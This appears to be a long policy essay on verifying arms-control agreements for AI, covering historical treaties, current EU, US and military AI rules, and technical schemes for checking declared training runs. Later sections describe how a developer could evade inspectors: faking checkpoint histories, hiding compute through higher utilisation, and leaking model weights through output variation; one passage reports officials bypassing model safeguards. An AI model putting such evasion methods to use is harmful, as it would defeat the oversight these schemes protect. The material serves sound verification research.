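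The two studies explain the change differently, though Jane Vaynman co-wrote both. In the earlier one, Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which could reliably count launchers but not missiles, so SALT I limited silos and submarines. Silos made missiles easier to recognise and to count from orbit, so this comparison alone can't show whether recognising them or counting them mattered more. The balance of forces had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, but by the 1970s it had roughly caught up.

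Military and civilian spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s, American intelligence expected to recognise a Soviet bomb in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without providing for inspections. During the 1970s, civilian spacecraft became able to approach and dock with other objects, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses began to use them too.

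Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviets repeatedly asked that the American Space Shuttle count as one. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that the Shuttle would never be used as one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify. Inspections might help, but they could reveal information that put military and civilian space systems at unacceptable risk.

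Some historians blame the failure to ban anti-satellite weapons on the collapse of relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the first talks had stalled months earlier, in the same year that the two governments signed a second agreement on missiles. In 1987 the superpowers also designed elaborate inspections for intermediate-range missiles, but they still could not agree on anti-satellite weapons. This is good evidence that general hostility was not the whole problem, though it does not rule out a more specific motive. The Reagan administration was pursuing missile defences in space, and a weapon able to hit a missile there could often hit a satellite, so a ban on anti-satellite weapons might have obstructed a programme it wanted to keep.

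Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Yet many states let inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the technology's low integration. Nuclear weapons have a few special missions, nuclear plants mostly produce electricity, and both tend to stand apart from other activities, so inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

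West Germany's position in 1967 fits this account. Its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets from West German nuclear companies, but they did not mention a risk to the rest of the country's defences. They also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by letting it confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. The superpowers also pressed other states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Low integration may explain why West Germany could tolerate inspections, but it does not show that the country would have volunteered for them.

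### How much the 29 cases can show

The theory explains these 29 cases well, but most of them are not a demanding test of it. For 22 cases it predicts "modest prospects", which allows for both success and failure. The failed missile freeze and the successful nuclear inspections belong to the same combination, and Vaynman and Volpe count both as consistent with the theory. Only the other seven cases test its bolder predictions. One of the five in the dead zone, biotechnology, did produce an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count it in the theory's favour because nobody can verify it properly. That is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to refute.

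The grades are also simple, with each technology scoring high or low, and Vaynman and Volpe decide which attributes deserve the most weight. They grade laser weapons as easy to distinguish, for example, although whether the protocol on blinding lasers covers a laser depends on what its designers intended. In other cases, an agreement had little to do with the technology. After 1918 the Allies forced inspections on Germany, where many of about 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in their appendix that the victors' power makes the effect of technology hard to isolate in this case.

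### From technologies to stages

Vaynman and Volpe compare whole technologies and do not test whether their theory explains differences between research, development and production. Applying the theory to these stages is an inference, though much of it seems to fit.

Weapons research often leaves few physical traces. It may need only a laboratory, some computers and a group of specialists, none of which looks particularly military in satellite images. Research also overlaps more with civilian work than production does. A 1963 American intelligence estimate found the early steps towards a plutonium bomb hard to distinguish from a peaceful programme. As a project approaches production, its purpose usually becomes clearer, because engineers have to choose a warhead, a casing or a launcher.

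Inspecting research can also expose more secrets than inspecting production. A finished missile reveals one design, which the state has often already shown in public. A weapons laboratory may be working on several designs, some ten years from use. An inspector there could learn what the state hopes to build, what it can't yet do and how a rival might respond. If the laboratory has commercial partners, their secrets are at risk too.

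Production is easier to inspect than research mainly when it needs large, specialised plants and yields objects that inspectors can count. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, as War on the Rocks points out, so in biology production is hardly any easier to judge than research. Some development work, such as missile flight tests, is also quite visible.

Coe and Vaynman's model suggests another reason for not inspecting laboratories. A project in early research is unlikely to produce a weapon soon, so λ is small and other states can accept weaker monitoring. If they miss the research, they may still notice the tests or the factory. States may have avoided inspecting research partly because they could wait for these later stages. Waiting is riskier with AI because no factory stage follows training.

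### Other reasons to leave research alone

Disclosure is one explanation for weak control of research. Another is that governments tend to keep their options open on a technology of uncertain value, as Lamberth and Scharre warn. Vaynman and Volpe answer that agreements can include flexible provisions, and that talks have also failed over weapons whose uses everyone understood. Their reply is fair for satellites in the 1980s but weaker for research, which is usually done because the result is uncertain.

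Economic value may matter more. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers between the wars could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could have checked such a ban fairly easily, because they would not have had to tell an army's vehicles from a farmer's. But the ban would also have deprived every economy of cars and tractors, a kind of loss their model does not include. Stopping a line of research could mean a greater loss, since nobody can list the products it might lead to.

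Knowledge is also difficult to limit, even when inspectors have full access, because scientists still know what they learned in a laboratory after it closes. Inspectors in Iraq could dismantle equipment, but the country kept the people who knew how to rebuild its programmes.

Arms control agreements and export controls generally leave basic research alone, even though scientists publish much of it and an inspector would find relatively few secrets. Economic value and the difficulty of limiting knowledge explain this better than the fear of espionage does. That fear explains more convincingly why governments keep inspectors out of weapons laboratories, which hold more secrets.

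All of this assumes that the governments want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once. Some supporters wanted disarmament, others a more stable balance, and others an advantage over the opponent. A state that leads in a promising area of research may think that limiting it would offer little to any of these groups.

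### Does AI training belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control military AI will face insurmountable obstacles. They expect military systems to look like civilian ones, with any signs of their purpose buried in the code, so an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell them apart. AI will also support many other weapons and products, and states would fear that even limited access could expose those too. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

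This conclusion is mostly about finished AI systems, not the machines that train them. War on the Rocks places a large training cluster "uneasily between the cases" of a missile silo and a biology laboratory. The cluster is hard to hide, but its chips may serve both a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day.

Of the four attributes of distinguishability, training does well only on physical properties. Military and civilian models share most of their development path, they can run in the same buildings, and a developer can convert one to the other by further training or sometimes just by giving it to a different user. Integration is also high. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe grade semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely integrated. They leave both out of their 29 cases because neither is a weapon and states have had little to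 gain from limiting them. No international agreement had limited either technology, but this is weak evidence about AI, since governments may now see more reason to try.

A rule can make the purpose of training less important. War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would only have to determine how much computing went into a model, not whether it was military. Nuclear inspectors similarly account for all the material in a civilian plant. The rule would burden many companies that have nothing to do with weapons, but declaring a run costs far less than giving it up, so the economic loss would be much smaller than under a ban on vehicles.

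AI training could go at least partly undetected, because satellites can't measure a training run inside a data centre or easily tell training from inference. An agreement would therefore need the cooperation of data centre operators, whereas the naval treaties did not need the cooperation of shipyards.

Disclosure would remain a serious problem. According to War on the Rocks, monitors might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which facilities support national security and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Even a series of brief reports could reveal the timing of the laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better tools. West Germany could open its reactors to inspection because they were separate from the rest of its defences. A data centre shared by companies and the armed forces is not separate in this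 way, so the inspection method would have to protect the secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism seems justified for a rule about a model's purpose. A rule about the size of training runs has better prospects, provided both governments would rather have warning of each other's progress than hide their own. War on the Rocks warns that a country would have no incentive to take part if it expected a large lead in AI to bring lasting dominance.

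## Which stages current rules on AI reach

The European Union, California and New York already use the size of a training run to decide which AI developers a rule covers. But these laws apply to companies, and they neither give governments a way to check one another nor limit what armed forces may build. The table shows the main rules at each stage at the end of 2026.

| Stage | Civilian developers | Armed forces |
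|---|---|---|
| Research on algorithms | Almost none | Almost none |
| Pre-training | EU notice for runs above 10^25 FLOP | Voluntary principles on design |
| Post-training and testing | EU evaluations; published safety frameworks in California | National weapons reviews; voluntary principles on testing |
| Internal deployment | Risk summaries sent to California | None specific to this stage |
| Release or fielding | EU documentation; published reports in California; US export controls | National weapons reviews |
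| Use | EU rules on risky uses | Laws of war |

### What the European texts leave out

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, excludes AI systems that a public or private organisation sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *Article 2 Scope*, Holistic AI's copy of the text as amended in 2026, also excludes systems and models that serve only scientific research, and "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. Tests in real-world conditions remain covered, so a company can try out a recruitment tool on invented applicants without the Act applying, but not on real ones.

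The military exclusion rests partly on the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, a copy of the Act's own explanatory note, adds that defence policy is subject to public international law. The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion considerably, so the Act still applies to a company that sells the same system to hospitals and to an army. The military exclusion also mentions only AI systems, whereas the research exclusions mention models too. A developer therefore probably keeps its duties for a general-purpose model even if a defence ministry builds an exempt targeting tool on it. The border with police work is less clear, and Verfassungsblog notes that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate from public security, which is not.

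The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. On paper, the convention applies to a system's whole lifecycle, and its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists planning, data collection, model building and fine-tuning as examples.

The convention's exclusions remove much of this coverage. It does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. For a dual-use system, the convention therefore covers the uses unrelated to national security. Research and development are exempt as long as nobody has made the system available for use and the testing could not interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer makes the system available, the system's design and development should in principle comply too, so the convention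 can later apply to work done before release.

The convention had not entered into force by September 2026. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, explains that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The only ratification was the EU's, dated 15 May 2026 in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a binding treaty in form that so far works mainly as a signal. Signatories are still legally bound not to defeat its purpose while they decide whether to ratify. If the convention enters into force, a conference of its parties will follow how states apply it, but the conference will not be a court and will not be able to impose sanctions.

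### European duties that begin with training

The AI Act excludes research, but developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since 2 August 2025, according to a European Commission FAQ (2025). All of them must document the model for regulators, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (Business Today, *EU's AI Act goes live*).

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach that number. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan runs of this size well ahead, so the notice can be due before training ends.

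The developer must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including any that arise during development, and it must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The documentation covers the training method and the amount of compute, so a regulator can learn a good deal about development from it, though mostly from the company's own account.

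These duties fall on a "provider", which for general-purpose models means a company that places one on the European market. A company that plans to sell its model in Europe therefore has to consider the Act during training, while one that trains an equally large model and keeps it for itself may have no such duty. For AI systems, the Act's definition of putting into service includes a company's own use, so internal deployment in Europe arguably counts, though this is unsettled.

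The rules are also weak on later changes to a model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes far less, so a company could probably change what a model does substantially and stay below the limit.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself through an interface or the source code, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Business Today, the Commission's AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts to help it evaluate risks. No other AI rule now in force comes as close to inspecting development.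 But the Commission's power over developers comes from its control of a large market, and states have no similar power over each other's armies.

### American reporting rules

The United States briefly had a rule that applied at an even earlier stage. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They also had to report how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These requirements applied whether or not the company meant to release the model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too.

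President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a way for companies and the government to work together on releasing frontier models, but Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes this as voluntary.

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. California's has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and secure unreleased model weights. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish a report that describes its intended uses and summarizes their risk assessments.

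These large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This is a rare rule written for internal deployment. But the company writes the summary itself, and the office has no inspectors to compare it with what happens inside the company. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the law does little about the Pentagon's use of a model.

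New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers are due to register from November 2026. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text dropped that ban. Neither California nor New York caps the size of a training run or requires approval before release.

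The state laws may not last in their present form, since Trump told the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. Even if they survive, a foreign government would see the published frameworks and reports but not the summaries on internal use, which go to American officials and are probably what it would most want to read.

### Military principles without inspectors

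Governments have also agreed several texts on military AI, some of which cover design and testing. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document, but the United States and China did not. The document affirms human responsibility for weapons that use AI and calls for risk assessments and robust testing. It also encourages states to share information about their national oversight where this is consistent with their security.

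The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have joined. It is the most specific of the military texts about development. Under it, states should engineer each system for a well-defined use, document data sources and design methods so that their own officials can audit them, test the system throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

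A defence ministry that followed the declaration for a planning tool would keep records of the model's training data and retest the tool whenever it replaced the model. Those records could be very useful to inspectors under a later agreement, but at present they stay inside the ministry, and the declaration does not require states to show them to anyone. A rival therefore learns about as much from the declaration as from the national weapons reviews under Article 36.

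The UN General Assembly has covered the widest range of stages, but in the most general terms. In December 2024 it affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and asked states for their views. This resolution is not binding, like nearly all Assembly resolutions on such matters. Another series of resolutions covers lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In October 2026 one of the Assembly's committees approved a call to negotiate an instrument on these weapons, with the support of 163 states, according to a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

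### What the November 2026 conference decided

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the blinding-laser protocol. In 2019 its members endorsed guiding principles, one of which calls for risk assessment as part of a weapon's design, development, testing and deployment. These principles are not binding either. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules at the convention's review conference in November 2026.

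The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference's members agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of government experts will develop an instrument over two years and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

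Accounts differ somewhat on who weakened the text. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, names Russia, while CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few states can hold back the rest. This is a problem for a rule on military AI, because the states with the most advanced programmes have the most to lose from it.

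It is too early to know which stages the new instrument will cover. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict both the development and the use of others. The conference president said the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under international humanitarian law (the law on the conduct of war) and which they can only regulate. That suggests rules about what a finished weapon does, with probably little about how its model was trained.

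Verification looks even more distant. The convention has no inspectors, and its members failed to review how well they apply the existing rules. Anews attributes that failure to disagreements over procedure.

### Export controls on chips, data and models

Export controls are binding, and officials check some of what they cover. They work best on chips, which have to be manufactured and shipped. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. The formula it adopted a year later multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip designed for data centres needs a licence if the result is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992. Another test covers smaller chips that are powerful for their size.

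Chip controls affect AI development by limiting how much compute a country can buy. But a licensing officer sees only the sale of hardware, not which models the buyer trains. The controls also barely cover a country's own chips, or chips that a foreign company rents in a data centre abroad.

Data, algorithms and models are harder to fit into the control lists. As SIPRI explains, authorities can treat them as "software" or as "technology". Software needs a licence if it is on a list or was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. Technology needs one if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach its listed performance. An image model trained to guide a particular missile would probably need a licence, but a general language model probably would not, even if an army later used it to plan strikes, because it was not designed for a listed weapon.

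Basic learning algorithms rarely meet either test, because they have so many other uses. The exemption for material in the public domain covers most models with openly published weights. "Catch-all" controls can apply to unlisted items, but only for certain end uses, such as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes or military use in a country under a UN arms embargo.

Enforcement is difficult even when the rules are clear. A model can leave the country as a file without passing through customs, so authorities have to rely on company audits and digital forensics. SIPRI suggests that governments state which military uses of AI, such as fully autonomous weapons, call for the strictest controls, and that they add specific technologies such as facial recognition to control lists. It does not suggest controlling every widely useful model, which would seriously disrupt AI development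 and trade.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

A year later the same administration used export controls on two models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic took its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline to comply with a government directive barring foreign nationals from using them (AP, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, 2026). The company had released Fable 5 widely that week. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available only to selected organisations.

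The order was a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mondaq, it required a licence for any export or transfer of the models, including to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. The concern was that users could get the models to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* quotes the company as saying that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same flaws. The government's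 evidence is not public in enough detail for an outsider to settle the dispute.

The department relied partly on its power over emerging technologies and also cited a rule on goods that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Mondaq, the order was new in treating a model itself as an item the department could control, and in treating giving someone access to the model as an export. A foreigner who types a question into a chatbot could then count as receiving an export, even though the weights never leave the company's servers.

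The restrictions were short-lived. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The department acted after release, on a problem that people outside the developer had found. According to Mondaq, public reports attributed the order to a warning about the bypass that another American company had given officials. The case resembles the arms control violations that were discovered when someone tested a weapon in the open. The department could also use its legal power before release, if it knew about the model. Many AI researchers are foreign nationals, so a letter forbidding them access to an unreleased model could interrupt its internal deployment and further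 training.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the newest American arrangement. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Internal controls can apply while a model is being trained or used internally, so the accord could cover stages that export controls usually miss.

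The accord's weakness is that nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". In early October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". How much an auditor learns will depend on what each company agrees to show. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised, separately, to let outside evaluators work inside their organisations. No foreign government signed the accord. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI the same month, but it is separate from the accord.

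## Checking declared training runs through computing hardware

Existing rules on training compute rely on figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check these figures. A rival government would probably insist on such a check.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay in War on the Rocks, sketches how the United States and China might declare large training runs to each other. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A technical secretariat run by both governments would compare narrow reports of chip use with an inventory of chips, and ask for access to a site if they did not match. Each government would only be notified of the other's large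 runs, which Daley considers a weaker bargain than a cap on what models can do.

### The size of the run

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the Nvidia H100's peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic, the run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in 29 days without interruptions. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including servers, network and cooling, the cluster would draw about 140 megawatts.

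The same run needs fewer chips if they are newer. Nvidia's B200 has a peak rate of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the same arithmetic. If B200s also ran at 40 per cent of their peak rate, about 44,000 of them could complete the run in 29 days. They would draw roughly 90 megawatts, assuming 2 kilowatts each. Training partly in 8-bit arithmetic could reduce the number of chips further.

The finished model is tiny by comparison. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 gigabits a second as a typical speed for one link at the edge of a data centre. Such a link could carry the whole model out in under three minutes. Inspectors who want to warn their government therefore have to do most of their work within the 29 days.

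### Registering the chips

A chip registry records each AI chip's serial number, owner and location, and every later sale, move or scrapping. Inspectors can use these records to calculate an upper limit on how much a company can compute. For example, a company with 100,000 chips of the older type can perform about 3.5 × 10^24 useful operations a day at the assumed rate.

New chips are easier to track than chips already in use because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through packaging to the data centre. For chips already in use, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that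 inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there.

A chip could also help prove its location remotely. Servers at known places send it a coded challenge and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracts that key could answer from somewhere else. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks on location, buyers and uses that the United States could introduce in about a year. They focus on export controls but think the methods could also serve international agreements.

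Physically counting chips needs no new technology, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. But a registry does not record what the chips compute, and it misses unregistered chips, including any in hidden data centres.

### Announcing the run

Before training starts, the developer declares the site, the chips, the dates and the planned amount of computation. It also describes the model and data in enough detail for inspectors to check whether the declared figures are consistent. A common approximation is that training a language model takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 10^26 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, inspectors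 would count only those.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much fuller declaration that includes the code, data, weights and intermediate results. The developer would make these available only for tests on secured computers, which would release just an agreed result, such as a pass or fail.

How much a declaration has to contain depends on the rule, and a limit on the size of training runs can be checked with less information than a restriction on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review all the code used for training on monitored clusters to check that it contains no relevant new methods. An agreement that restricted research might need this review, but it would expose some of the developer's most valuable ideas.

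The announcement warns the other government and gives inspectors specific claims to test. It can't establish that the claims are true, that this is the developer's only run, or that nobody will train the model further later. Cloud companies can already supply some supporting evidence, because they record chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing. Ansari rates these records as currently deployable for monitoring. However, each company has records only of its own customers, and a developer with its own data centre may not use a cloud provider.

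### Sealing the records

During training, the developer's software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model's weights and the training state. It then computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The verifier receives the hash, and the developer keeps the checkpoint. If inspectors later ask for the checkpoint, the developer has to produce a file with the same hash, so it can't rewrite the run's history after learning which parts they want to test.

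Sealing a record prevents later changes, but the record may already be false. The developer could also leave something out, so Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway to hash everything that enters or leaves the data centre. Engineers would place it on every external link, at a point where the traffic is normally no longer encrypted. The gateway overwrites any packet fields where an operator could hide a message, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either. It then hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator and the verifier both contribute to the random numbers it uses. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of whatever goes to the verifier, so neither party has to trust the other's processors.

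Some information could still leak. The wording of a model's answers varies slightly in ways that inspectors can't fully predict, and an operator could use this variation to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could send out about 40 megabits a second, enough to transfer the trillion-parameter model in about five days. Making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers have recently come close to doing so.

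The gateway also depends on someone watching the building for hidden cables and radio signals. Its designers intended it for clusters that answer customers' questions. A training cluster would probably send out less traffic, but the gateway would not show what the cluster's chips were doing internally. Nobody has yet demonstrated the complete device in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, far below the speed of a real link, although similar components already run at full speed elsewhere.

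### Testing a sample

Inspectors can't repeat the whole run, so they choose sealed records at random. If a fraction f of the records is false and they check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check n records at random, they find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If 0.1 per cent are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is large. The formula assumes that the developer can't predict which records will be checked and that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, inspectors need about twice as many checks.

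To test part of a training run, inspectors load one checkpoint, repeat the computation with the declared code and data, and compare their result with the next checkpoint. If the developer saves 10,000 checkpoints, one about every four minutes, repeating the segment between two consecutive checkpoints takes about 290 chip-days. Repeating 300 segments would take 3 per cent of the original run's computation and occupy 3,000 chips for 29 days. More frequent checkpoints reduce the computation needed for each test but require more storage. The weights alone take up 20 petabytes for 10,000 checkpoints and 200 petabytes for 100,000.

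The inspectors' chips would be in what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and operates the machines, while the developer controls the room around them and restricts what leaves it. Baker and colleagues still list building such clusters as an open task. Repeating a computation may also give slightly different results, because the order in which chips add numbers affects the rounding. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a cheater could try to keep discrepancies within that tolerance.

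A developer might also invent a training history for its model. It could join records from two different runs, leaving a false segment only where they meet. One bad segment in 10,000 would escape 300 random checks about 97 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running low-compute tests on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. A developer could instead write training code that copies finished weights hidden in the data. To make this harder, inspectors can require random starting weights and a random order of data, and test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data the model has just seen.

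Researchers have tried these defences only in a limited number of experiments, and someone may find a new attack. The random order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates new data as it learns. As of 2026, repeating part of a run is a well-defined research method but has not yet been tested as an inspection procedure. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include it.

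### Accounting for the remaining chip time

Even a perfect set of records can't show that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors also have to compare the chip time available with the time that the declared run needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into useful work. At 40 per cent, the declared run would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. If the engineers secretly reached 50 per cent, they would need only 56 million chip-hours. They could use the other 14 million for a hidden run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

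Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume high chip utilisation, so that a cheater gains nothing by running its chips efficiently. An honest but less efficient developer would then have chip time it couldn't explain. They suggest that the verifier help such a developer reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps for payment. The United States seems very unlikely to offer this help to a Chinese laboratory, or China to an American one.

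**Power readings** help with the count. A meter on each server records electricity use over time, and from this inspectors can work out when the chips were active and roughly how hard they worked. They can't simply convert electricity use into a number of operations, because utilisation varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the work and how well engineers have set it up. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready to use now for coarse detection, but found no published study of how often it mistakes other heavy computing for AI training. In tests with cooperative users, software that combined power readings with other signals recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested such software on work disguised as something else.

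**Network monitors inside the cluster** give a closer view by copying a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. Inspectors compare this sample with what the declared run should have produced. One monitor could receive enough data to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it has to discard most of it. Monitors between individual chips would reveal the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to fit them. Monitors between servers are more practical but reveal less. According to Baker and colleagues, confirming from this data that a cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem.

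**Built-in chip security** would make chips a source of evidence. With secure boot, a chip starts only with approved system software, which could sign a certificate for every job, linking a set of weights to particular code and data. The UK AI Security Institute has used a related feature, confidential computing, in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run a safety evaluation without exposing private information. But the pilot did not have to withstand a government determined to cheat. In 2024 alone, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such security features. Some chip flaws are permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

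A chip could also count its own operations. The H100 already has counters, but its designers built them to find faults, and the operator can access them through the chip's control software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work had started in early 2026, the meters would become common between late 2031 and 2034.

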